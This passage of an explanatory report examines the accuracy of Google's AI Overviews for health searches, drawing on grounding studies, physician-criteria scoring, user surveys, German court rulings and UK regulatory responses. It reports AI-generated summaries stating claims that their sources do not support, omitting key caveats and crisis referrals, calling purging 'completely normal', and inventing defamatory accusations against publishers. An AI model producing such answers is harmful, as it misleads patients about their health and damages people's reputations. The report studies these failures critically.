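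Advice to consult a health professional appeared in 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets. The coders evidently did not count the standard disclaimer that Google prints under health overviews, since the figure would otherwise have been far higher. The 11% rate fits badly with Google's later claim that overviews "frequently" mention seeking medical attention, although Google may have changed the feature since April 2025, and many questions about babies don't need a doctor. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has established which questions should carry such advice. When they reworded some questions in neutral, positive and negative versions, between 13% and 21% of overviews firmly recommended consulting a professional, depending on the version.

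In the code of the results pages, the researchers also found 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users, about 11% of all the overviews it produced for these searches. The hidden overviews were clearly worse: 16% had little to do with the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. When a snippet was present, only 31% of the hidden overviews agreed with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. The hidden overviews also often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material.

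Google therefore seems to check at least some overviews after its model writes them, and the check catches some bad ones. Google could have used the same mechanism to hide the liver summaries in January without changing the model, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

### A test with 3,611 health questions

Agnoli and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far. They started with HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. They kept the 3,611 conversations in English about a health problem that a medical professional could feasibly address. A program sent each one to Google word for word, with the language set to American English, and saved the overview and the first five ordinary results, excluding videos.

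The overviews and the ordinary results drew on rather different pages. Overviews that cited anything linked to 8.5 pages on average, but included only 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary results. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the overviews' citations, and Britain's NHS supplied 3.1% and 1.5%. Commercial health sites had larger shares in the overviews. WebMD supplied 1.4% of the ordinary results and 2.0% of the overviews' citations, and Healthline supplied 1.3% and 1.8%. The American National Institutes of Health supplied about 12% of both.

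The team then scored the pages on six criteria from two standard checklists for health websites. Ordinary results did better on four and about the same on the other two. Even the widest gap was small. About 64% of ordinary results had an identifiable expert author or reviewer, or came from a government or academic institution, compared with 59% of the pages in overviews.

These results appear to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, who found that overviews cited more credible websites than the first page of results did. Most of the conflict disappears when the comparison accounts for position on the page. On Xu and colleagues' credibility scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the overviews' sources scored slightly lower on average than the top three ordinary results (0.736 against 0.753) but higher than the top ten (0.730 against 0.696). Since people mostly read the first few links, the comparison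 with the top five is probably the fairer one for health searches.

#### Do the cited pages support the statements?

Agnoli and colleagues measured grounding with HallOumi, an AI model that judges whether a document supports a statement. They treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and compared it only with the pages Google had attached to it. A statement passed if those pages supported at least half of its factual sentences.

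The overviews contained 24,060 statements. The researchers could check 12,175 of them, and HallOumi found support in the cited pages for 47.1% of those. Another 4,996 were factual claims with no citation. The rest were headings, conversational text, or statements for which HallOumi found no support but could not read every cited page.

HallOumi is too strict, however. Human coders went through 100 statements and judged that the cited pages supported 67 of them. HallOumi passed only 51 of those 67 (76.1%). It correctly rejected 30 of the other 33 (90.9%). The researchers used these two rates to estimate the true share:

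(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 ÷ 0.670 ≈ 0.567

So the cited pages probably supported about 56.7% of the checkable statements. The correction was based on only 100 statements, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45.3% to 68.6%. Even at the top of that range, the cited pages would not support nearly a third of the statements.

An unsupported statement may still be true. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. The parent couldn't have told from the links whether the advice was right.

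About 9.4% of overviews cited no sources, rising to 17.6% for high-risk questions. Long questions account for much of this. For single questions of 44 words or fewer, the shares were 5.8% overall and 7.5% for high-risk questions.

Overviews whose statements were well supported by their sources scored no better on the physicians' criteria for medical quality than poorly supported ones, and overviews without any sources scored about the same as the rest. The model may be answering largely from what it learned in training, or Google's system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right. Google pointed out that the disputed summaries linked to reputable websites, but in either case that is weak evidence that the summaries were good.

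### How the summaries scored against physicians' criteria

Every HealthBench question has its own list of criteria, typically about 12, each worth up to 10 points. An answer gains points for what the physicians wanted to see and loses them for what they warned against. For example, one criterion awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The score is the total divided by the most points an answer could earn.

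The table illustrates this with invented criteria for the liver search, used to mark two overviews. The first is a correct list of normal values, and the second is the same list with a false reassurance added.

| Invented criterion | Points available | Correct list only | List with false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives typical values for the common tests | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tells readers to use the range on their own report | +7 | 0 | 0 |
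| Warns that serious liver disease can come with normal results | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| States that normal results rule out liver disease | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| **Total out of 20** | | **5 (25%)** | **−3 (−15%)** |

The first overview contains no false statements but scores only 25%, so a low score can mean that an answer is wrong, incomplete, or both.

The real overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They earned 21.6% on the criteria for completeness, such as important steps, caveats and warning signs, and 54.2% on accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues found that 89% of the lost accuracy points were for correct information the overviews left out. Only 11% were for stated errors, which therefore lowered the accuracy score by very roughly five percentage points.

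#### How many contained a harmful claim?

This study could offer some support for Google's claim about the "vast majority" of overviews. For 861 questions, the criteria included a general check for factual errors, which 93.4% of the overviews passed.

The results were much worse when physicians had named a specific mistake to look for. They did this for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained at least one of the inaccurate or potentially harmful claims they had named. One such mistake was recommending blood level checks every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Even among overviews that had passed the general check, 28% made a mistake that the physicians had named, so a reviewer who asks only whether anything looks wrong can evidently miss many errors.

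The 22.2% figure doesn't show that the same share of all health overviews is harmful, because the physicians presumably named mistakes where they expected them, and "inaccurate or potentially harmful" covers minor errors as well as dangerous ones. Of the 3,474 overviews that the researchers marked, about 458 (13%) contained a named mistake. The true share with some error could be higher, because the other overviews may contain mistakes that nobody anticipated.

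The rate also varied with the type of question. It was 35.4% for questions that tested whether an answer went into enough depth, 27.5% for those where the evidence was uncertain, and 13.0% for emergencies.

The study's best result was on emergency questions, where 94.9% of 413 overviews referred the person to care with the right urgency. Google deserves credit for this, since missing an emergency is the worst mistake a health summary can make. About 21 overviews still got the urgency wrong, and a similar error rate could affect many people in a service with billions of users.

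#### How far to trust the scores

HealthBench questions are much longer than ordinary searches, and some combine several turns of a conversation. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the 1,714 single questions of 44 words or fewer. The combined score for accuracy and completeness rose only from 39.3% to 39.6%, so long questions don't seem to explain the low scores. But 44 words is still very long for a search, and nobody knows how well the result applies to searches like "lft reference range".

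The length of the answers matters more. The physicians wrote their criteria for chatbots, whose replies tend to be longer than the overviews, which averaged 283 words. Longer overviews scored a little better. The completeness score of 21.6% is therefore low partly because overviews are summaries, and one that met every criterion might be too long for anyone to read. Even a short overview, though, has room for a one-sentence warning that normal results can accompany serious disease.

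GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, did the marking. In a check on 3,000 answers that physicians had already graded, it agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the check used only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, while about 85% of the criteria in the study were specific to one question. All the criteria behind the 22.2% figure were question-specific, so the study's most worrying number depends on the kind of marking that the researchers tested least.

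Another important limitation is that Agnoli and colleagues compared only the sources of overviews and ordinary results, and did not mark the ordinary results against the physicians' criteria. A patient who skipped the overview and read the top five pages might have learned more, or might have picked up just as many mistakes and taken longer. The researchers suggest that people hide or ignore overviews until they improve, and they urge Google to switch them off for complex or risky questions. These precautions may be sensible, but without marks for the ordinary results, the study can't show that patients would be better off.

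### Why did another study find only 11% of claims unsupported?

Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims from overviews that appeared in the spring of 2026 and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. The pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Health had the highest share of supported claims among the 19 subjects, at 94.8%, although the sample included only 74 health overviews. That leaves about 5% of health claims unsupported, compared with about 43% in Agnoli and colleagues' corrected estimate.

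Most of this difference probably comes from how the two teams counted. Xu and colleagues used an AI model to split each overview into single facts, then checked each fact against all the pages the overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues kept whole paragraphs and bullet points together and accepted support only from the pages attached to each one.

The studies by Xu and colleagues and by Agnoli and colleagues could give the same text opposite scores. Suppose a bullet point about ALT contains three factual sentences and links to a hospital page. The hospital page supports one of the sentences, and a charity page that the overview cites further down supports the other two. Xu and colleagues would count three supported claims. Agnoli and colleagues would count one unsupported statement, because the linked page supports fewer than half of the bullet point's sentences.

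The checkers also differed. Xu and colleagues accepted claims that the pages supported only in broader terms, while HallOumi marked many statements as unsupported that people would have passed. Agnoli and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation of overviews, featured in the New York Times, in which HallOumi classed 67% of statements as supported. Xu and colleagues' figure was 89%, and the large gap again suggests that the results depend heavily on the method.

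Harder questions explain some of the gap, but perhaps not much. In Agnoli and colleagues' sample, the share of supported statements fell only from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex.

Xu and colleagues' figure is the better guide to whether Google's model makes things up, though it may be too high. The team couldn't read videos or social media posts, and if those had supported every claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Agnoli and colleagues' figure is more relevant to a patient who clicks the link beside a sentence and expects to find the same information there.

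Neither method would notice missing caveats, so a bare list of correctly copied liver values could pass both tests.

### Do people check what they read?

An unreliable summary does less damage if people treat it as a starting point, and many say they do. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,653 American adults in April 2025. Among those who had seen AI-generated answers to their health searches, 65% said they always or often went on to follow links, 24% said they sometimes did, and 8% said they rarely or never did.

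Records of what people click are less encouraging. Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes figures from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. When a results page had an AI summary, users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. The study covered 900 people, according to TheWrap's *Google’s AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*.

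These figures alone don't prove that summaries discourage clicking, because Google may show summaries for easier questions that need no further reading. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without increasing user satisfaction. So overviews probably do reduce checking, although people didn't check much before.

The survey and the click data don't necessarily contradict each other. Pew counted searches of every kind, and someone who ignores the links after looking up a film might read several pages about a lump. But the difference between health searches and other searches seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 65% and 8%. Some survey respondents were presumably describing what they think they ought to do.

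For *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* (2025), Wardle, Urbani and Wang asked 27 people in 2024 to look up health questions and talk through what they were doing. About a third commented on the overviews, and most of those who read them were sceptical. Five people said they skipped the overviews, including one who remembered the overview about eating rocks. Nobody reported ending their search at the overview.

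That is better evidence of caution than a survey answer, but the participants may have been more careful than usual because a researcher was sitting with them and asking whether they trusted what they saw. They were also acquaintances or local contacts of the researchers, and 74% had a degree. Overviews were brand new at the time, and people may have become less cautious since.

Later surveys suggest that people read the summaries without trusting them much. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that in August 2025, 53% of those who had seen AI summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. The center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports that by February 2026, 60% of American adults said they read them, including 72% of those under 30. Both surveys covered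 searches in general, so the results may not describe how people treat a summary about their own illness.

About half of Wardle and colleagues' participants said they trusted an answer more when it matched something they had already seen or heard. This kind of checking is a reasonable way to catch invented facts but a poor way to catch omissions, because a patient who compares one bare list of liver values with another will find that they agree and feel more confident.

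A doctor would be more likely to notice what was missing, but patients don't often bring up what they have read. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 12% of people who look for health information online said they always or often discussed it with their doctor or other health care provider, while 46% said they rarely or never did.

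## What scrutiny and legal liability followed during 2026?

In February the Guardian reported that Google gave the health warning on its AI Overviews very little prominence. That warning may be the only caution patients get, since few discuss what they read online with a doctor. In May a German court held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, though the case concerned two publishers rather than health information. No health or medical-device regulator is known to have acted on the January findings.

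### Where Google put its health warning

The February report, which the Irish Examiner republished, found no warning in the part of a health overview that people see first. Users had to select "Show more" and read to the end of the longer text to find a note in smaller, lighter type. In it, Google told them to consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis and said that AI responses may include mistakes.

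Google did not deny any of this. Its reply that overviews carry a "clear disclaimer" could be true wherever the disclaimer appears.

Sonali Sharma, a researcher at Stanford University, criticized the warning's placement. She said a summary at the top of the page feels like a complete answer, so many people stop before they reach the button. Pat Pataranutaporn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that warnings interrupt people's automatic trust in an answer, and that users may leave out relevant context or misjudge their own symptoms. Tom Bishop of Anthony Nolan, a blood cancer charity, wanted the warning at the very top, in type as large as the rest.

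Google could easily move the warning, but the report cites no experiment in which a more prominent warning changed what people did. A more prominent one might not have helped much with the liver summaries, because a general warning about mistakes would not have added the caveats they lacked.

### Did overviews point people to help?

Common Sense Media tested something close to Google's claim that overviews mention medical attention "when appropriate". Between May and July 2026, its researchers ran 652 mental health prompts on American accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. They judged that 214 of the prompts given to each feature, AI Overviews and AI Mode, clearly called for a crisis hotline or a medical referral. AI Overviews provided one in 58% of those cases, leaving about 90 without, and AI Mode provided one in 77%.

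The results were worse for psychosis and eating disorders, which the charity Mind had raised in January. AI Overviews gave a hotline or referral for 47% of psychosis prompts and 38% of eating disorder prompts, compared with 89% and 65% for AI Mode. When a tester wrote "I feel better after I vomit", an overview replied that this was completely normal and explained the biology. AI Mode can use earlier searches in a session, which helped it recognise signs of purging that AI Overviews missed.

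Some of these failures were searches for which Google showed no overview, which can be the right decision, particularly if the page shows Google's separate crisis box instead. Many prompts also only hinted at the danger, which may be why the results look much worse than those for emergencies in the September test of health questions. But AI Mode's higher scores suggest that Google could improve the overviews with technology it already has.

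### The Munich ruling

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making a series of statements in AI Overviews about two publishers (LG München I, 2026). Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. News of the ruling came out in June, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) gave its date as 12 June.

The claimants were a Munich publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and one of its companies, which publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond. In January 2026, they searched for the shop's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. One overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. According to this overview, the publishers lured customers into subscription traps, demanded payment from people who had already paid, and changed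 names to avoid identification. Another overview stated that the publishing house billed people after phone calls that never happened.

Google's system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers. Google pointed to complaints on review sites, but the court found that anonymous reviews did not establish the accusations, and that none described customers unknowingly signing up for subscriptions.

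#### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

Under a 2018 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, operators of search engines that merely help people find other sites' content have to act only once they have been told of an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should cover AI Overviews.

The Munich court disagreed because the overview had its own wording and structure, with an opening verdict, a list of the supposed scam's features and advice on what to do. Most importantly, it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court attributed the text to Google because the company had chosen to offer the AI and alone controlled its algorithms.

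The court also found that the reasons for leniency toward search results didn't apply to overviews. People don't need overviews to navigate the web, as they do search results. Google can compare a summary with the pages behind it, even though it cannot investigate every site it links to. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers might have nobody to sue, since the linked sites had never made the false claims.

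Google's lawyers argued that users can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a publisher can be liable for a self-contained statement on a front page even if readers could learn the truth by reading on. It also found that nothing in the overview suggested the text might be unreliable, and noted that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. A more prominent warning would therefore have weakened only part of the court's reasoning.

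Under the judgment, Google can in principle rely on freedom of opinion. The court gave that freedom less weight because an algorithm's output mainly serves Google's business and does not express anyone's conviction, and because these opinions rested on false facts. The trade magazine Security Management inaccurately reported that the court gave AI statements no free speech protection.

#### Removing the text was not enough

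The disputed overviews no longer appeared by the time of the judgment. Google argued that the publishers therefore no longer needed an injunction. The court disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty for repetition, and because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the statements again.

By the same reasoning, if someone had a valid German legal claim over the liver summaries, Google's quiet removal of them in January would not by itself have ended the claim.

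The publishers' experience also resembles the British Liver Trust's. On 2 February the publishers emailed Google a formal complaint, and Google directed them to an online form. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court criticised Google for not comparing the overview with its sources even after these complaints.

#### Google's appeal

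Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. In a statement added to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the company said overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. That is a weak answer, because the court mainly objected to claims that the linked pages did not contain.

There is no known decision on the appeal. A first-instance court issued the ruling in urgent proceedings, where the parties only had to show that their factual claims were credible, so other courts may well disagree.

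### The surgeons' case in Frankfurt

A German court considered a medical AI Overview in September 2025, before the Guardian's investigation. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, plastic surgeons asked the Frankfurt Regional Court for an urgent order over an overview about penis enlargement. The overview wrongly stated that surgeons sever the part of the penis hidden inside the body and move it outside, when they actually cut ligaments that hold the penis in place. The surgeons feared that the description would scare patients away.

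They lost because the court read the overview as a whole. Bullet points just below the sentence explained that the operation loosens the ligaments, so the court concluded that readers would understand what really happens.

The surgeons relied on competition law, which forbids a dominant company from unreasonably obstructing other businesses. The court accepted that a false overview could do this, and said health information must meet particularly strict standards of accuracy and clarity. It also considered it sufficiently likely that overviews reduce visits to other websites.

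Reports differ on whether the court treated the overview as Google's own statement. PPC Land says the court rejected the argument that overviews are merely third-party information, while heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* says the court left the question open. The court probably expressed doubts about Google's argument without needing to decide the question, since the surgeons would have lost either way.

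If a German court read the liver summaries in the same way, the result would depend on text that the Guardian's screenshots may have cut off. A clear caveat directly below the numbers might protect Google from liability, but one behind "Show more" would be a weaker defence. The Frankfurt court relied on an explanation that readers would see almost immediately, and the Munich court was reluctant to assume that people read on.

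### Could a patient sue over a summary that names no one?

The Munich ruling would help a patient with only part of a claim. The law firm SKW Schwarz explains that when courts treat an AI answer as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text. But someone who writes a misleading health article isn't automatically liable to everyone who reads it.

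The publishers could sue because the overviews named them and damaged their reputations. A patient suing over a list of liver values would have to rely on a different right, because the list names nobody. The section of the German Civil Code that the publishers used also protects life, body and health, but a patient would normally have to prove fault and an injury to win damages under it. The publishers needed to prove neither because they sought only an injunction.

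Suppose a woman with undiagnosed cirrhosis reads in an AI Overview that her ALT is normal, cancels her follow-up appointment and learns a year later that she has liver cancer. If she sued Google, she would first have to show what it displayed that day. That would be difficult unless she took a screenshot or Google kept a copy and had to produce it, because, as Menczer points out, no record of such harm exists outside the platform. She would also need to show that she cancelled because of the overview, and that the appointment would probably have led to earlier treatment and a better outcome.

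Google would have a further defence if every number was correct. The Munich court relied mainly on claims that the linked pages did not contain, but a liver summary might copy a hospital's figures accurately. The court also refused to ban one statement that appeared in neither overview, because it was at most a conclusion that readers might draw. Under German law on reputation, an implied statement is unlawful only if it is a factual claim that readers can hardly avoid inferring. "My result is in the normal range, so my liver is healthy" is a natural inference, but Google could argue that it isn't an unavoidable one. A court might apply a stricter standard where health is at stake.

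The patient's best evidence of fault might be the July 2025 report in which charities warned Google about this search. The Munich court suggested that a duty to check an overview might begin only after a complaint, but would then cover more than obvious violations. A patient injured after July 2025 could argue that Google knew about the danger and left the summary in place.

A false overview of a clinic's treatments would be easier to challenge, because the Frankfurt court did not require the overview in its case to name the surgeons. A clinic or commercial health website could argue that a false overview unreasonably obstructed its business. Such a case might get a dangerous overview removed, but it would not compensate an injured patient.

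No court is known to have ruled on a patient's claim for harm caused by an AI Overview. The closest cases are against OpenAI. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a Florida man's July lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) nearly killed him. In October, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication, sued over advice they call dangerous and inaccurate. The claimants still have to prove that the advice caused the harm, but a long chatbot conversation may give them much better evidence than a search summary that changes from one day to the next.

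### Did any regulator act?

The nearest thing to an official response was a written answer from Zubir Ahmed, a British health minister, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Health Education* (2026). The parliamentary question, submitted on 12 January, the day after news of the removal, was about what the health department was doing to regulate health advice in AI overviews. Ahmed replied a week later that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI tools that qualify as medical devices, but that general-purpose systems such as search summaries may instead fall under the Online Safety Act. He said the government had asked Ofcom, the communications regulator, to use its existing powers.

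Ahmed overstated the act's scope by describing misleading health information as one of the harms it protects users from. In Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025), another minister explained that the act requires search services to tackle illegal content and protect children from harmful content, but does not stop adults from seeking legal content, including about health. A list of normal liver values is legal. The act could be more relevant to the answers that Common Sense Media obtained on children's accounts, though those tests took place in the United States.

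PIF says the charities' 2025 report went to Ofcom and to Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, before the Guardian's investigation. There is no sign that Ofcom took action over the liver summaries. A parliamentary committee concluded in July 2025 that the Online Safety Act was "already out of date" on generative AI. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) reports that MPs renewed their calls for reform in May and that the government resisted.

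Two bodies also examined health AI more broadly, though neither can order Google to change a summary. A national commission advising on AI regulation in healthcare published its recommendations in September, and the government will respond separately, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). Mind began a year-long inquiry into AI and mental health, which PIF's *Mind charity launches first global inquiry into AI and mental health* links directly to the Guardian's findings.

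Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, imposed a rule on AI Overviews in June. Its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers effective controls over how its generative AI uses their content, but does not set a standard for medical accuracy.

### What did Google change later?

Google does not appear to have announced any general change to how overviews present test results or where it puts the health warning. It told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the prompts in the organisation's report, but the researchers did not verify those changes before publication.

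The follow-up box that Google added to overviews in May could help someone with a blood test result if they know to add their age and sex or ask what a normal value can miss.

Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs*, reported in October that ads in AI Mode and AI Overviews could now include certain pharmaceutical products, as a Google spokesperson had told the trade publication Adweek. The change gives Google another commercial reason to keep showing the summaries for medical searches, though it doesn't make them less accurate.
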